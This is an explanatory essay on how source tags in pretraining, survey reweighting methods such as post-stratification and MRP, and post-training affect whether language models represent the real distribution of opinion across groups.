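Whoever writes a fixed list of tags has to anticipate what people will want to know. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) needed seven topics to compare its method with CTRL, but CTRL's roughly 50 codes covered only five of them, leaving out the military and space. Similarly, the tags "left" and "right" would miss a disagreement between shopkeepers and cyclists about car-free streets if it didn't follow party lines.

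Castillo and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't commit to a small set of tags in advance, because adding one later means restarting training. For their Mancelle models, they took features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any one token. It supplied 65,536 features from one of Google's Gemma models. The researchers removed those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, and grouped similar ones. The 3-billion-parameter Mancelle model ended up with 844 groups, each described in plain language.

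The tags apply to passages of roughly a paragraph or two instead of whole documents. A passage can have many tags at once, and the model receives them through a separate channel from the text. The tag vocabulary is still fixed before training, but combinations of its 844 features can describe far more than a short list of labels.

The features come from the passage the model is about to predict, which is a problem for opinions. The researchers call their approach "curated, controlled information leakage". They also joined pieces of different documents to make the text harder to predict from context, so that the model would rely more on the features. This is a sensible way to build a model that does what its tags specify, but the more a tag reveals about the text, the less there is for the model to learn about the variety of opinions under that tag.

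Mancelle learns something about how common its tags are. After each passage, it predicts the probability that each feature will be active in the next one. In theory, the best possible predictions equal the features' frequencies in the corpus after similar text, which is information that ordinary metadata conditioning omits. However, when the model generates text without a user's tags, it activates the most probable features instead of sampling them according to their probabilities. If support for car-free streets had a 60% probability and opposition 40%, and there was room for only one of them, the model would activate support every time. Sampling would avoid this loss of the less common view, but the results would still reflect the corpus rather than the population.

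Learned features are also harder to check than an outlet's name. The researchers tried to turn a one-sentence request into a combination of features by matching it with the features' descriptions. The similarity between this combination and the one they had derived from examples was only 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. A learned correction raised it to 0.41. So a feature described as "support for public transport" may not have quite the effect its description suggests.

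Any method that has to read the whole corpus takes a lot of computation. The researchers estimate that labelling enough text to train Mancelle without repeating any of it would take about half as much computation as the pretraining. Ceron and colleagues' classifier needed about a day on one graphics processor for every 100,000 documents. At that rate, a billion documents would take 1,000 processors about ten days.

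### Typical members instead of whole groups

When given a group's tag, a model should produce the group's whole range of opinions. If 80% of posts on a cycling forum support car-free streets and 20% oppose them, the answers under the forum's tag should split the same way. An ideal learner would reproduce this split, but a real model may answer only as the group's most typical member would.

A classifier can misrepresent a group's opinions if it uses those opinions to decide who belongs to the group. Suppose 100 left-leaning people write about car-free streets, and 80 support them. If the classifier treats support as a sign of being left-leaning, it might recognise 90% of the supporters as left-leaning but only 30% of the opponents. It would then tag 72 supporters and 6 opponents as left-leaning, so support in the tagged group would be 92% instead of 80%. A language model could learn this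 data perfectly and still present left-leaning people as more uniform than they are.

Labels based on communities can have a milder form of the same problem. Jiang and colleagues grouped people by the party whose politicians they followed, and left out those who followed politicians from both parties, who may well have had more mixed opinions.

Looking only at a model's most probable next word can create a stereotype too. When the researchers gave the Republican model the words "Dr. Fauci is a", its most probable next word was "liar", while the Democratic model's was "hero". Anthony Fauci was then a leading American public health official. These two words alone make the parties look completely opposed, though the Republican model had learned a mixture of views, giving "liar" a probability of 2.96% and "hero" 2.13%. In an April 2020 survey, Democrats rated Fauci only 8.4 points higher than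 Republicans did on a 100-point scale.

CTRL's recommended settings would hide such a mixture because they nearly always select the most probable word. Keskar and colleagues chose them to avoid wrong answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. If 37% of a group holds an opinion, the same settings could keep that opinion out of the model's output.

There is some evidence that political labels produce more uniform answers in larger models. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) told models to take on political personas and judge whether content was harmful. The personas' judgments clustered by ideology, and the clusters were tighter in larger models. Larger models may understand ideologies better or stereotype them more, and only comparing their judgments with real people's could show which. The personas were given in prompts, so the result is indirect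 evidence about tags in pretraining.

### Finer tags and sparse data

A natural reply is to use finer tags. "Republican, under 35, lives in a city" covers fewer kinds of people than "Republican", which includes people who disagree about a great deal. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) suggests that researchers could build community models for individual states, metropolitan areas or congressional districts. With finer groups, a model should be less likely to treat one typical Republican as representative of all Republicans.

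This helps if the tags describe who the writers are, but finer descriptions of what they think have the opposite effect. Documents tagged "supports car-free streets except for deliveries" disagree even less than those tagged "supports car-free streets", so even more of the information about prevalence is in how often each tag occurs.

Using finer groups also leaves less text for each group. Jiang and colleagues had about 72,000 Republican users and 4.8 million of their tweets. Divided equally among the 435 congressional districts, that would be about 166 users and 11,000 tweets per district. If one tweet in a thousand concerned a particular policy, a model would have about 11 tweets per district to learn from. Even if those tweets came from a random sample of the district's Republicans, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points.

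As with small websites, a model can partly make up for this by learning from similar groups. Combining several tags, such as party, age and place, also lets it learn about each tag from far more text than carries all of them. But where there is little text, the model has to assume that a group resembles others with similar tags. If young Republicans in one city have unusual views on car-free streets, the model probably won't learn that from 11 tweets.

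## When reweighting sources corrects the distribution and when it distorts it

A model trained with good tags may learn how opinion is distributed in each group, but someone still has to combine the groups into an estimate for the whole population. Survey researchers face the same task when graduates or older people answer more often than everyone else. A standard method is post-stratification, which estimates each group's opinions separately and then averages the groups according to their sizes in the population. The formula given by Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, amounts to

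estimated share = Σ *W*(group) × share within the group

where *W*(group) is the group's share of the population, for example from a census.

With a tagged model, a researcher would put each group's tag in front of the question, record the probability the model gives to each view, and average these probabilities across groups. This is the same weighted average over sources as before, except that the weights come from the population instead of the corpus. To simulate individuals rather than estimate percentages, the researcher could draw a tag at random according to the population shares and then sample an answer.

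With fixed weights, a phrase such as "customer parking" can still change what each group says, but not how much each group counts.

### Reweighting the answers or the training data

A developer could instead reweight the documents before training. Suppose group A wrote 80% of a corpus and group B wrote 20%, although each is half of the population. The training loss would weight each document from A by 50/80 = 0.625 and each document from B by 50/20 = 2.5. Repeating B's documents and dropping some of A's would have a similar effect. An ideal learner's untagged answers would give the two groups equal weight, and users would benefit without knowing that tags exist. The developer needs provenance metadata to set the weights, but the metadata doesn't have to appear in the training text.

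But the weights are right for only one subject. Say group A wrote 80% of the text about car-free streets but only 40% of the text about schools. The same weights would reduce A's share of the text about schools from 40% to 14%, which is much further from half. Survey weights are similarly limited, and Gelman points out that they depend on the whole survey even though they look like a fact about each respondent. Seven CBS polls in the week before the 1988 presidential election had identical designs, yet the weight for men ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 times the weight for women, because each sample happened to contain a different mix of people.

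Reweighted training also changes much more than opinions. The model would learn vocabulary and facts from each of B's documents with four times the weight of each of A's, and undoing this would require retraining. Reweighting the answers avoids these problems. It requires running the model once per group for each question, and a researcher can switch from a city's population to a country's by changing the group weights. But it works only if the model responds accurately to its tags.

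### The same text with two different publics

Suppose 70% of the writers in group A and 30% of those in group B support a policy, and the model has learned both figures perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% | |
| Support among writers | 70% | 30% | 62% with corpus weights, 50% with population weights |
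| True support if writers are typical | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| True support if many supporters keep quiet | 75% | 55% | 65% |

If writers are typical of their groups, the corpus overstates support by 12 percentage points, and reweighting removes the error. If true support in the two groups is 75% and 55%, the corpus understates support by only 3 points, and reweighting increases the shortfall to 15. The text and the weights are identical in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the corpus which one applies.

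Reweighting can do harm because the corpus contains two errors that may partly cancel out:

corpus share − true share = (corpus share − reweighted share) + (reweighted share − true share)

With the quiet supporters, this is 12 − 15 = −3. The 12 points come from having too much text from group A, the more favourable group. The −15 points come from writers, mainly in group B, being less favourable than the people they are supposed to represent. Reweighting removes the 12 points and leaves the −15.

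Reweighting helps whenever the error from the mix of groups and the error within the groups point in the same direction. If true support in the two groups were 65% and 15%, true overall support would be 40%, and reweighting would reduce the error from 22 points to 10. When the errors point in opposite directions, reweighting helps only if the error from the mix is more than twice the error within the groups. In the original example, the error from the mix would have to be more than 30 points, and it is 12.

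This can happen in ordinary settings. Shopkeepers who like car-free streets may not post on the shopkeepers' forum because they don't want to argue with their colleagues. The forum's text would then exaggerate how much shopkeepers oppose the policy, and reweighting would give that exaggeration more influence.

### What has to be true of the groups

*Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) sets out two conditions for reweighting surveys. Within each group, respondents' average answer must match the whole group's, apart from chance. Every group must also have a nonzero probability of responding.

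For a corpus, the within-group condition means that among people in the same group, how much someone writes can't depend on their opinion. Smaller groups make this more plausible. If shopkeepers who post differ from other shopkeepers only because they are older, dividing shopkeepers by age solves the problem. But as groups get smaller, some soon have no one in them. Ben-Michael and colleagues considered eight characteristics, including education, income, race and party, in a Pew poll of 2,062 people from October 2016. These characteristics have 12,347 combinations, and those with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

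In a survey, an empty group is obvious because it has no average to put into the formula. A language model will produce an answer for any tag, even one that never appeared in its training data. So a researcher who post-stratifies a model's answers has to check how much text each group contributed, which requires access to the training data or at least its tag counts.

The researcher also has to know the population shares. Censuses provide them for age, sex and place, but not for everything that shapes opinion. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, note that there is no undisputed figure for how many American adults support each party. Pollsters sometimes use election results instead. Pew Research Center's *2026 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2026) describes weighting a national survey partly by turnout and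 candidates' official vote shares in the 2024 presidential election.

Finally, the tags have to correspond to groups of people, and web domains don't. A country has a population, but nobody can look up what proportion of the public belongs to a newspaper's website, because a few hundred people write for it, perhaps millions read it, and many of those also read its competitors. A forum is closer to a group of people, but one resident can post on both the cycling forum and the shopkeepers' forum, some posters live in other cities, and most residents post on neither. The earlier example assumed the weights of 40% and 60% for the two forums.

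Audience surveys could supply weights for news outlets. If 30% of adults mainly get their news from one outlet, that outlet would get a weight of 30%. For this to work, its articles would have to match its audience's opinions, but the highest correlation Chu and colleagues found between the two was 0.46.

A researcher could also infer the weights from a poll. If support is 80% on one forum and 30% on the other, and a poll finds 50% among residents, the weights must be 40% and 60%. The researcher could then apply them to questions that no poll has covered. This would be worth trying, but the weights might not carry over, because people who stay quiet about streets may be vocal about schools. With thousands of domains and only a few polls, very different sets of weights would fit the polls equally well.

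### When only the totals are known

Researchers often know how many people are young and how many live in cities, but not how many young people live in cities. Gelman describes a New York survey that took its population figures from a larger survey with about 2,000 people in the city. That is enough to estimate the number of white women, but not the number of white women aged 30 to 45 who are married and didn't finish high school.

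The usual solution is raking. The researcher adjusts the weights so that the age totals match the population, then does the same for the place totals, which disturbs the age totals a little, and repeats until both match. A developer could rake a model's country, age and date tags in the same way.

Raking fails when opinion depends on a combination of characteristics. Suppose a corpus has equal amounts of text from young city residents, young rural residents, old city residents and old rural residents. In the population, 40% of people are young and urban, 40% are old and rural, and the other two groups make up 10% each. Half of the people are young and half live in cities, as in the corpus, so raking changes nothing. If 80% of young city residents support a policy and 40% of everyone else does, true support is 56%, but the raked estimate is 50%.

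Ben-Michael and colleagues connect this to the 2016 election, when many state polls in the Upper Midwest showed the wrong candidate ahead. One reason was that pollsters had not adjusted properly for white voters without a university education in that region, a combination of race, education and place. Their method matches the separate totals exactly and the combinations approximately, giving priority to simpler combinations. Like raking, it produces a single set of weights that applies to every question in a survey.

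### What unequal weights cost

Even when reweighting removes an error, it makes the estimate noisier. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the cost with a figure called the design effect:

design effect = *n* Σ *w*ᵢ² / (Σ *w*ᵢ)²

Here *n* is the number of responses and *w*ᵢ is the weight of response *i*. In the example, 80% of documents have a weight of 0.625 and 20% have a weight of 2.5. The average weight is 1, so the design effect is the average squared weight, 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.56. Dividing the sample size by 1.56 leaves 64% of it, so 1,000 documents count as about 640.

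If each of those documents came from a different writer, and 800 came from group A, reweighting would increase the margin of error from 2.8 to 3.6 percentage points, which is small compared with the 12-point error it would remove. But the margin of error grows quickly when a group has hardly any text. If group B had written only 1% of the documents, the design effect would be about 25, reducing the effective sample size to about 4% of the actual one.

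A training corpus may contain millions of documents on a popular subject, so losing a third of them would hardly matter, but losing a third of the documents on a local or unusual subject could.

Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same answer whether or not the groups disagree about anything. Roderick Little and Sonya Vartivarian examined this in a 2005 paper on nonresponse. They showed that the effect of weighting depends on how strongly the groups' characteristics predict both who responds and what people answer. In terms of tags:

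| | Tag unrelated to the opinion | Tag related to the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups write equally often | Almost no effect | Can reduce noise |
| Groups write at different rates | Adds noise without reducing bias | Reduces bias, and noise can rise or fall |

If 62% of both groups supported the policy, for example, reweighting would leave the estimate at 62% but shrink the effective sample by 36%. When a tag strongly predicts opinion, reweighting can instead reduce noise by correcting for a sample that happened to include too many people from one group.

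Gelman (2007), in *Rejoinder*, describes a case in which a large imbalance did little harm. Some polls in 1988 picked households at random and interviewed one adult in each. In theory, someone from a household with three adults should get three times the weight of someone who lives alone, because they were a third as likely to be selected. But comparing the sample with the census gave a weight of only 1.35 to 1.53 in two CBS polls, because it is easier to find somebody at home in a large household. The polls had used the theoretical weights or none, so their samples badly misrepresented household sizes. This barely affected the results, because household size had almost nothing to do with how people voted.

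Both lessons apply to a corpus. A developer should set weights by comparing the text with the population, rather than by relying on a theory about who writes, and shouldn't correct for every available tag.

### Groups with very little text

Post-stratification estimates each group's opinion using only that group's data. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) also uses data from the other groups. A statistical model first predicts opinion from characteristics such as age, sex and place. It then moves each group's own average part of the way towards the prediction, and further when the group has little data. Finally, the researcher averages the group estimates, weighted by population size as before.

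In a simplified form, the estimate for a group with *n* responses is

[*n*/(*n* + *k*)] × the group's own share + [*k*/(*n* + *k*)] × the predicted share

where *k* is large when groups usually stay close to their predictions. If they typically differ by about 10 percentage points, *k* is about 25. Take the congressional district from the previous section with 11 relevant tweets. If 9 of them, or 82%, support a policy and the prediction from similar districts is 60%, the estimate is 67%. With 1,100 tweets at 82%, it would be above 81%.

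Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, measured how much this helps. Kim repeatedly drew small samples from a Korean survey of about 8,700 people's media habits, such as whether they use YouTube or AI services, and compared estimates for 14 groups defined by sex and age with the full survey. With 100 respondents, MRP was about as accurate as separate averages for each group would be with 384. MRP's average error fell from 8.8 percentage points with 50 respondents to 3.0 with 800.

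The method was overconfident, though. Its 95% intervals contained the full-survey figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% of the time with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the errors built into the model.

A language model trained on tagged text does something similar to MRP when it generalises from one small website to others like it. In MRP, a researcher can see how much each group's estimate borrows from other groups, but in a language model this is hidden in billions of parameters. The model might borrow heavily even for a group that has plenty of text of its own. A sensible compromise might be to use the language model's answer for each group as one input to an MRP model, alongside whatever survey data exist.

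### Why a huge corpus can be worth a few people

None of these methods helps with people who keep quiet because of what they think. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the damage:

sample share − population share = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and holding the view, and *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample. σ measures how divided the population is. It equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion that holds the view, so it is largest when the population is evenly split.

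Suppose a city of a million people is evenly divided on a policy, and 1.2% of supporters and 0.8% of opponents write about it online. The corpus then has 10,000 writers, 60% of them supporters, so it overstates support by 10 percentage points. The correlation between supporting the policy and writing about it is only 0.02, yet a random sample of 25 residents would typically be about as accurate as those 10,000 writers. Collecting ten times as many posts from the same writers wouldn't reduce this error.

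Meng applied the formula to a large survey about the 2016 presidential election. For estimating support for Donald Trump, self-reports from about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Usually nobody can calculate ρ, because that requires the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was a rare exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley and colleagues took three online surveys that had asked people whether they were vaccinated and compared the results with the CDC's count of American adults who had received at least one dose.

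| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 | Design effect | Weights for education and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 1.4–1.5 | No |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points | 4.4–4.8 | Yes |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points | 1.1–1.2 | Yes |

At the end of May, the Facebook survey put vaccination at 70%, compared with the CDC's 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). In a population of about 255 million US adults, a correlation of only about 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to produce that 17-point error. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the survey's quarter of a million weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

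Weighting explains only part of the difference between the surveys. People with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the weighted Facebook sample but 39% of the population, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. But the Household Pulse survey did correct for education and race, and its vaccination estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. It had about 16,000 effective responses after weighting by Kish's measure, but its error was as large as you would expect from a random sample of about 13 people. People who answered must have differed from people of the same education and race who didn't.

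Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, two of the characteristics in the Facebook survey's weights. Its error rose by 1 point to 2 points, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 points at the time. How a survey found its respondents therefore mattered more than how it weighted them. Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access to those who had none. A web corpus has no equivalent, because developers take whatever people have chosen to publish.

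The same problem appeared in India and Germany. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a follow-up on India, the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses, and its weighted estimates were off by 37 points on average. A survey with a median of 2,700 responses was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official figures for adults under 60. The median error was 9.8 points, and of the 29 surveys with statistically significant errors, 24 were too high.

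### Levels, trends and rankings

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two of the Facebook survey's designers, agree in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but argue that their critics judged it by the wrong standard. They had built it to detect changes and compare places, and a constant bias cancels out of both. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with official figures. A random sample would have needed thousands of people to rank the states equally well, because it has to be accurate in every state.

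They also point out that Meng's ρ includes mistakes in people's answers as well as bias in who answers. For a corpus, ρ would also include errors in classifying the text.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's defence is right about rankings but weaker for trends, because the survey's bias grew. Its error was a few points in January and 17 points in May, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. They reply that the survey still closely followed the ups and downs within each state. That is true, but following a trend's direction is easier than measuring its size.

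This suggests that a tagged model's shares could be accurate enough to show which of two countries supports a policy more, but far too inaccurate to estimate how many people support it. A developer could reasonably offer comparisons between groups before offering percentages.

### Weighting methods combined with language models

Nobody seems to have post-stratified the answers of a model pretrained with source tags. The MAPLE models could provide a first test, because their country tags correspond to populations of known size. Researchers could ask a GlobalOpinionQA question under each country's tag, weight the answers by adult population, and compare the total with the surveys. They should also compare each country separately, since errors in different countries can cancel out in the total.

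The most complete combination of the two methods so far is *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), which used GPT-4o to infer the age, sex, past vote and current preference of real X (formerly Twitter) users from their profiles and recent posts. An MRP model then adjusted the results to the American population. The final poll before the 2024 presidential election used 1,054 users and correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.).

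Cerina took several steps that people building a pretraining corpus usually don't. The system removed accounts that didn't belong to individual people and counted each remaining user once, however much they posted. It used half of its search allowance on trending topics of any kind, to avoid sampling only political enthusiasts. The political searches looked for all the candidates' names together, because separate searches would have collected too many supporters of minor candidates and so selected users by the opinion the poll was meant to measure.

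The result is impressive but easier to achieve than it sounds. Only six states changed hands between 2020 and 2024, so repeating the 2020 winners would have got 45 of 51 right, and GPT-4o's instructions included each state's 2020 result. How people voted last time is also an unusually good characteristic to weight by, and opinions on car-free streets have no equivalent record. And because GPT-4o inferred the users' characteristics from their posts, some of the groups may be circular, as viewpoint tags are.

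Other projects have used a model to simulate survey respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that "digital twins" estimated American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same Pew study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

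Population weights can't fix that, just as they couldn't correct a model that had learned only each country's majority view. Kim cites an example from a 2026 working paper by Gordon and colleagues, in which post-stratifying simulated respondents left the remaining error in the distribution about the same.

Kim's own experiment tested whether simulated respondents can help with a group that a survey missed. Two language models each answered the media questions as a large set of invented Koreans. Kim then removed one of the 14 groups from the real sample and estimated its answers in several ways. The table shows the average error of each method with 50 real respondents from the other groups.

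| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Simulated answers as a starting estimate for the group | 14.4 points |
| MRP without simulated answers | 11.1 points |
| Simulated answers, corrected for their errors in other groups | 9.5 points |
| MRP with simulated answers as an extra predictor | 8.3 points |

The starting estimate did not help because only data from the missing group could have changed it, and there were none. With 800 respondents, its error was still 14.4 points, while that of ordinary MRP had fallen to 4.6. Using the simulated answers as a predictor worked better because real respondents in other groups showed how far to trust them. However, Kim designed the predictor method after seeing the main results, and with the other language model it improved on ordinary MRP by less than a point, so the test needs to be repeated on new data.

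Reweighting could not correct the group aged 10 to 19. Only 15.5% of that group in the survey were 19, but everyone in the simulated group was 19 because the simulated population included nobody younger. Giving these 19-year-olds more weight would not have made them resemble the group's younger members. A corpus has similar gaps wherever a tag such as "Tanzania" covers only people who write in English.

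A model's estimates improve most when it is given real survey results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of 16 language models by the size of the random sample of people that would be equally accurate on average. On 961 older survey questions, the models were as accurate as samples of 6 to 23 people. A sample of 23 is typically off by about 10 percentage points on a question that splits 60/40. Combining all 16 models raised the equivalent sample size only to 25, because they mostly make the same errors. This is Meng's problem again, since the models probably learned from much the same writers.

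For groups within the American public, such as one party's voters, the best model's estimates were as accurate as a poll of 27 members of the group. When Bang and colleagues put the real result for the whole population in the prompt, the estimates became as accurate as a poll of 163. On the same 60/40 question, the typical error would fall from about 9 points to 4.

This method starts with a known total and uses the model only to estimate how the groups differ, whereas post-stratification builds the total from the groups. The simplest version, which Bang and colleagues call an anchor, takes the known total and adds the model's figure for the group minus its figure for everyone. In the example with quiet supporters, the model gives 70% for group A, 30% for group B and 50% overall, while a poll would find 65% overall. The anchored estimates are 85% for group A and 45% for group B. The total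 is now right, but group A is 10 points too high and group B is 10 points too low, because supporters in group B were much more likely to keep quiet than those in group A. Finding these errors would require a survey of each group.

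## How post-training changes the distribution a model reports

Most people use language models that have been post-trained after pretraining. Even if provenance tags in pretraining taught a base model what share of each group holds each view, later training on example answers and human preferences could change how often the model expresses those views.

### Emulation and estimation

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. They had the models represent seven populations: the American public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

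The table shows the average total variation distance from the survey for emulation (counting a model's individual answers) and estimation (asking it for percentages). A uniform guess has a distance of 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
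| Olmo, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models emulated every population better than the post-trained models did, but they beat the uniform guess in only 11 of the 21 combinations of model and population. The post-trained models never beat it. On Wasserstein distance, the base models beat the uniform guess in 20 of the 21 combinations, so their misplaced answers were usually close to the right ones on the scale.

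All three base models beat the uniform guess on total variation distance for Democrats and very liberal people, but none beat it for Republicans or very conservative people. This is partly because opinion in the two right-wing groups was more evenly spread, which helps a uniform guess. But the base models were also further from Republicans' opinions (0.28 to 0.30) than from Democrats' (0.24 to 0.26).

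Post-trained models' estimates were closer to the survey than their base models' in 14 of 21 cases, although all three post-trained models were less accurate than their base models for very conservative people. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger commercial model, had the lowest average distance from the survey, at 0.142. Its base model isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can check how much of its accuracy comes from post-training.

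The researchers had to prompt the two kinds of model differently, but some of their choices should have helped the kind that did worse. They sampled the post-trained models' emulated answers at a high temperature, which makes answers more varied. They also averaged several estimates from each base model, which smooths out errors, but took only one from each post-trained model.

For the two larger pairs, the post-trained model's stated percentages were more accurate than the base model's emulated answers. So someone who only wants to know how common a view is should probably ask a large post-trained model for percentages. A researcher who needs simulated people to explain their views has more reason to use a base model.

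### Differences between groups

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the differences between the six groups. The base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. If Democrats and Republicans really differed by 20 percentage points on a question, a base model would typically show a difference of 14 points and a post-trained model 40.

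The base models may shrink the differences even more than this, because sampling noise makes the groups look further apart than they are. With about 80 usable answers per question, two samples from the same distribution would differ by about 0.10 by chance.

The base models were also better at showing which groups were most alike. The rank correlation between their distances between groups and the real distances was 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. The doubled differences are consistent with the Pew study described earlier, in which simulated respondents also exaggerated how much demographic groups disagree.

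Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model to play a single character, a helpful assistant. When someone asks for a Republican's opinion, the model may give the assistant's impression of a Republican. A helpful assistant answers a factual question with what it knows, so the same character would be good at estimation. A simpler possibility is that post-training makes all outputs less varied. The post-trained models' answers to a question shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as the base models' answers, which fits both explanations.

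Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found much the same split. In every model family they could compare, the instruction-tuned model was worse than its base model at producing a realistic spread of answers. Asking once for the whole distribution gave less than half the error of simulating individual people and adding up their answers.

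### Flattening when a model answers for a group

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one about abortion and one about unauthorized immigrants. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd. They described 395 kinds of people to the models by sex, race, education and religion, and recorded the probability the models gave each answer.

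They then counted the groups in which one answer had more than 95% of the total. On abortion, 40% of the groups in the survey were this uniform, compared with 80% of the groups as GPT-4 and the largest Llama represented them. On immigration, 30% of the surveyed groups were this uniform, compared with nearly all of the groups as GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models represented them. The smallest Llama represented the groups as less uniform than the other models did, but it was also slightly less accurate on abortion.

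The real groups were probably even more divided than those figures suggest. The survey had about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per group on average, and a group with only one respondent can't show any disagreement.

The study's accuracy scores show the flattening in another way. Li and colleagues calculated how often a model's answer would match that of a random member of the same group:

match rate = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ

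Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people who give answer *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the model's probability of giving it. On immigration, a perfectly calibrated model would match people's answers 45% of the time, and a model that always gave each group's most common answer would match them 59%. All four models matched 55% of the time, more often than a calibrated model would, because they gave too much weight to common answers.

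Li and colleagues think flattening happens because training rewards a model for matching individual people's answers. In the city where residents split 50/30/20 on car-free streets, a model that answers in those proportions matches a random resident 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of the time, while one that always favors broad expansion, the most common view, matches 50% of the time. So if training rewards matching, the best strategy is to always give the largest group's answer.

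The argument is mathematically right, but it describes post-training better than pretraining. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the corpus, as shown earlier, whereas post-training can reward single answers. Li and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show when the flattening began, but the comparison with base models above suggests it began in post-training.

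They also found that the models' answers for broad and narrow groups were inconsistent. When GPT-4 was given a person's sex, race and education, its dominant answer was that abortion should always be a personal choice. When it was also given the person's religion, its dominant answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In a real survey, the average over religious groups has to equal the figure for everyone. Post-stratifying such a model's answers could give different national totals depending on how finely the researcher divided the population.

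### Over-balancing when a model states percentages

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu et al.) showed that the same post-trained model can flatten opinion in the probabilities it assigns to answer letters and over-balance it in the percentages it states.

The two also often differed in which answer was most common, and had the same top answer on 56% to 68% of questions when the prompt named no country. Telling the models which country to represent made little difference. Agreement rose by about 4 points for OLMo and 1 point for Llama, and fell by 3 points for Qwen.

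Mixing the two distributions, as Liu and colleagues propose, makes the top answers agree, but very little mixing is enough to do this. Suppose the letter probabilities are 90/10/0/0 and the stated percentages are 35/40/15/10. A mixture with only 6% of its weight on the letter probabilities comes to about 38.3/38.2/14.1/9.4, which puts the first answer on top. The model would still choose that answer 90% of the time, although the mixture gives it only 38.3%.

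Uncertainty can produce over-balanced percentages even if a model wasn't trained to be even-handed. If a model assigns equal probability to 90% and 30% support for a policy, its best estimate is 60%, which is closer to an even split than either. Liu and colleagues' main comparison used only post-trained models, so it doesn't show whether post-training made the percentages more even. The evidence that post-training causes over-balancing is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it causes flattening.

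Over-balancing could also occur on settled science, where a model might present an established finding and its rejection as two reasonable sides. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested for this in 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small post-trained models. The prompts ranged from neutral to strongly skeptical.

A judging model rated nearly every response low on false balance, however skeptical the user was, so false balance was not the main failure. On climate change, Llama used phrases asserting the consensus almost three times as often when the user was strongly skeptical. Qwen's use of them increased less, and Mistral's hardly changed.

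But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker under the same pressure. In five-turn conversations about climate change, it also became less firm about basic facts but corrected myths more firmly. The results are reassuring about one kind of false balance in three fairly old models, but we can learn little from them about contested opinions, where it is often right to present several views and the question is how much weight to give each.

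### Which stage removes the variety

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages with different data. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct kept more until DPO removed it. The data affected when and how sharply variety fell, but not how much remained at the end. The measure can't identify which perspectives disappeared, so a model could keep plenty of variety in its wording while losing a minority opinion.

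Jang and colleagues found that the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew with each stage of post-training, and that further training on ordinary text did not change it.

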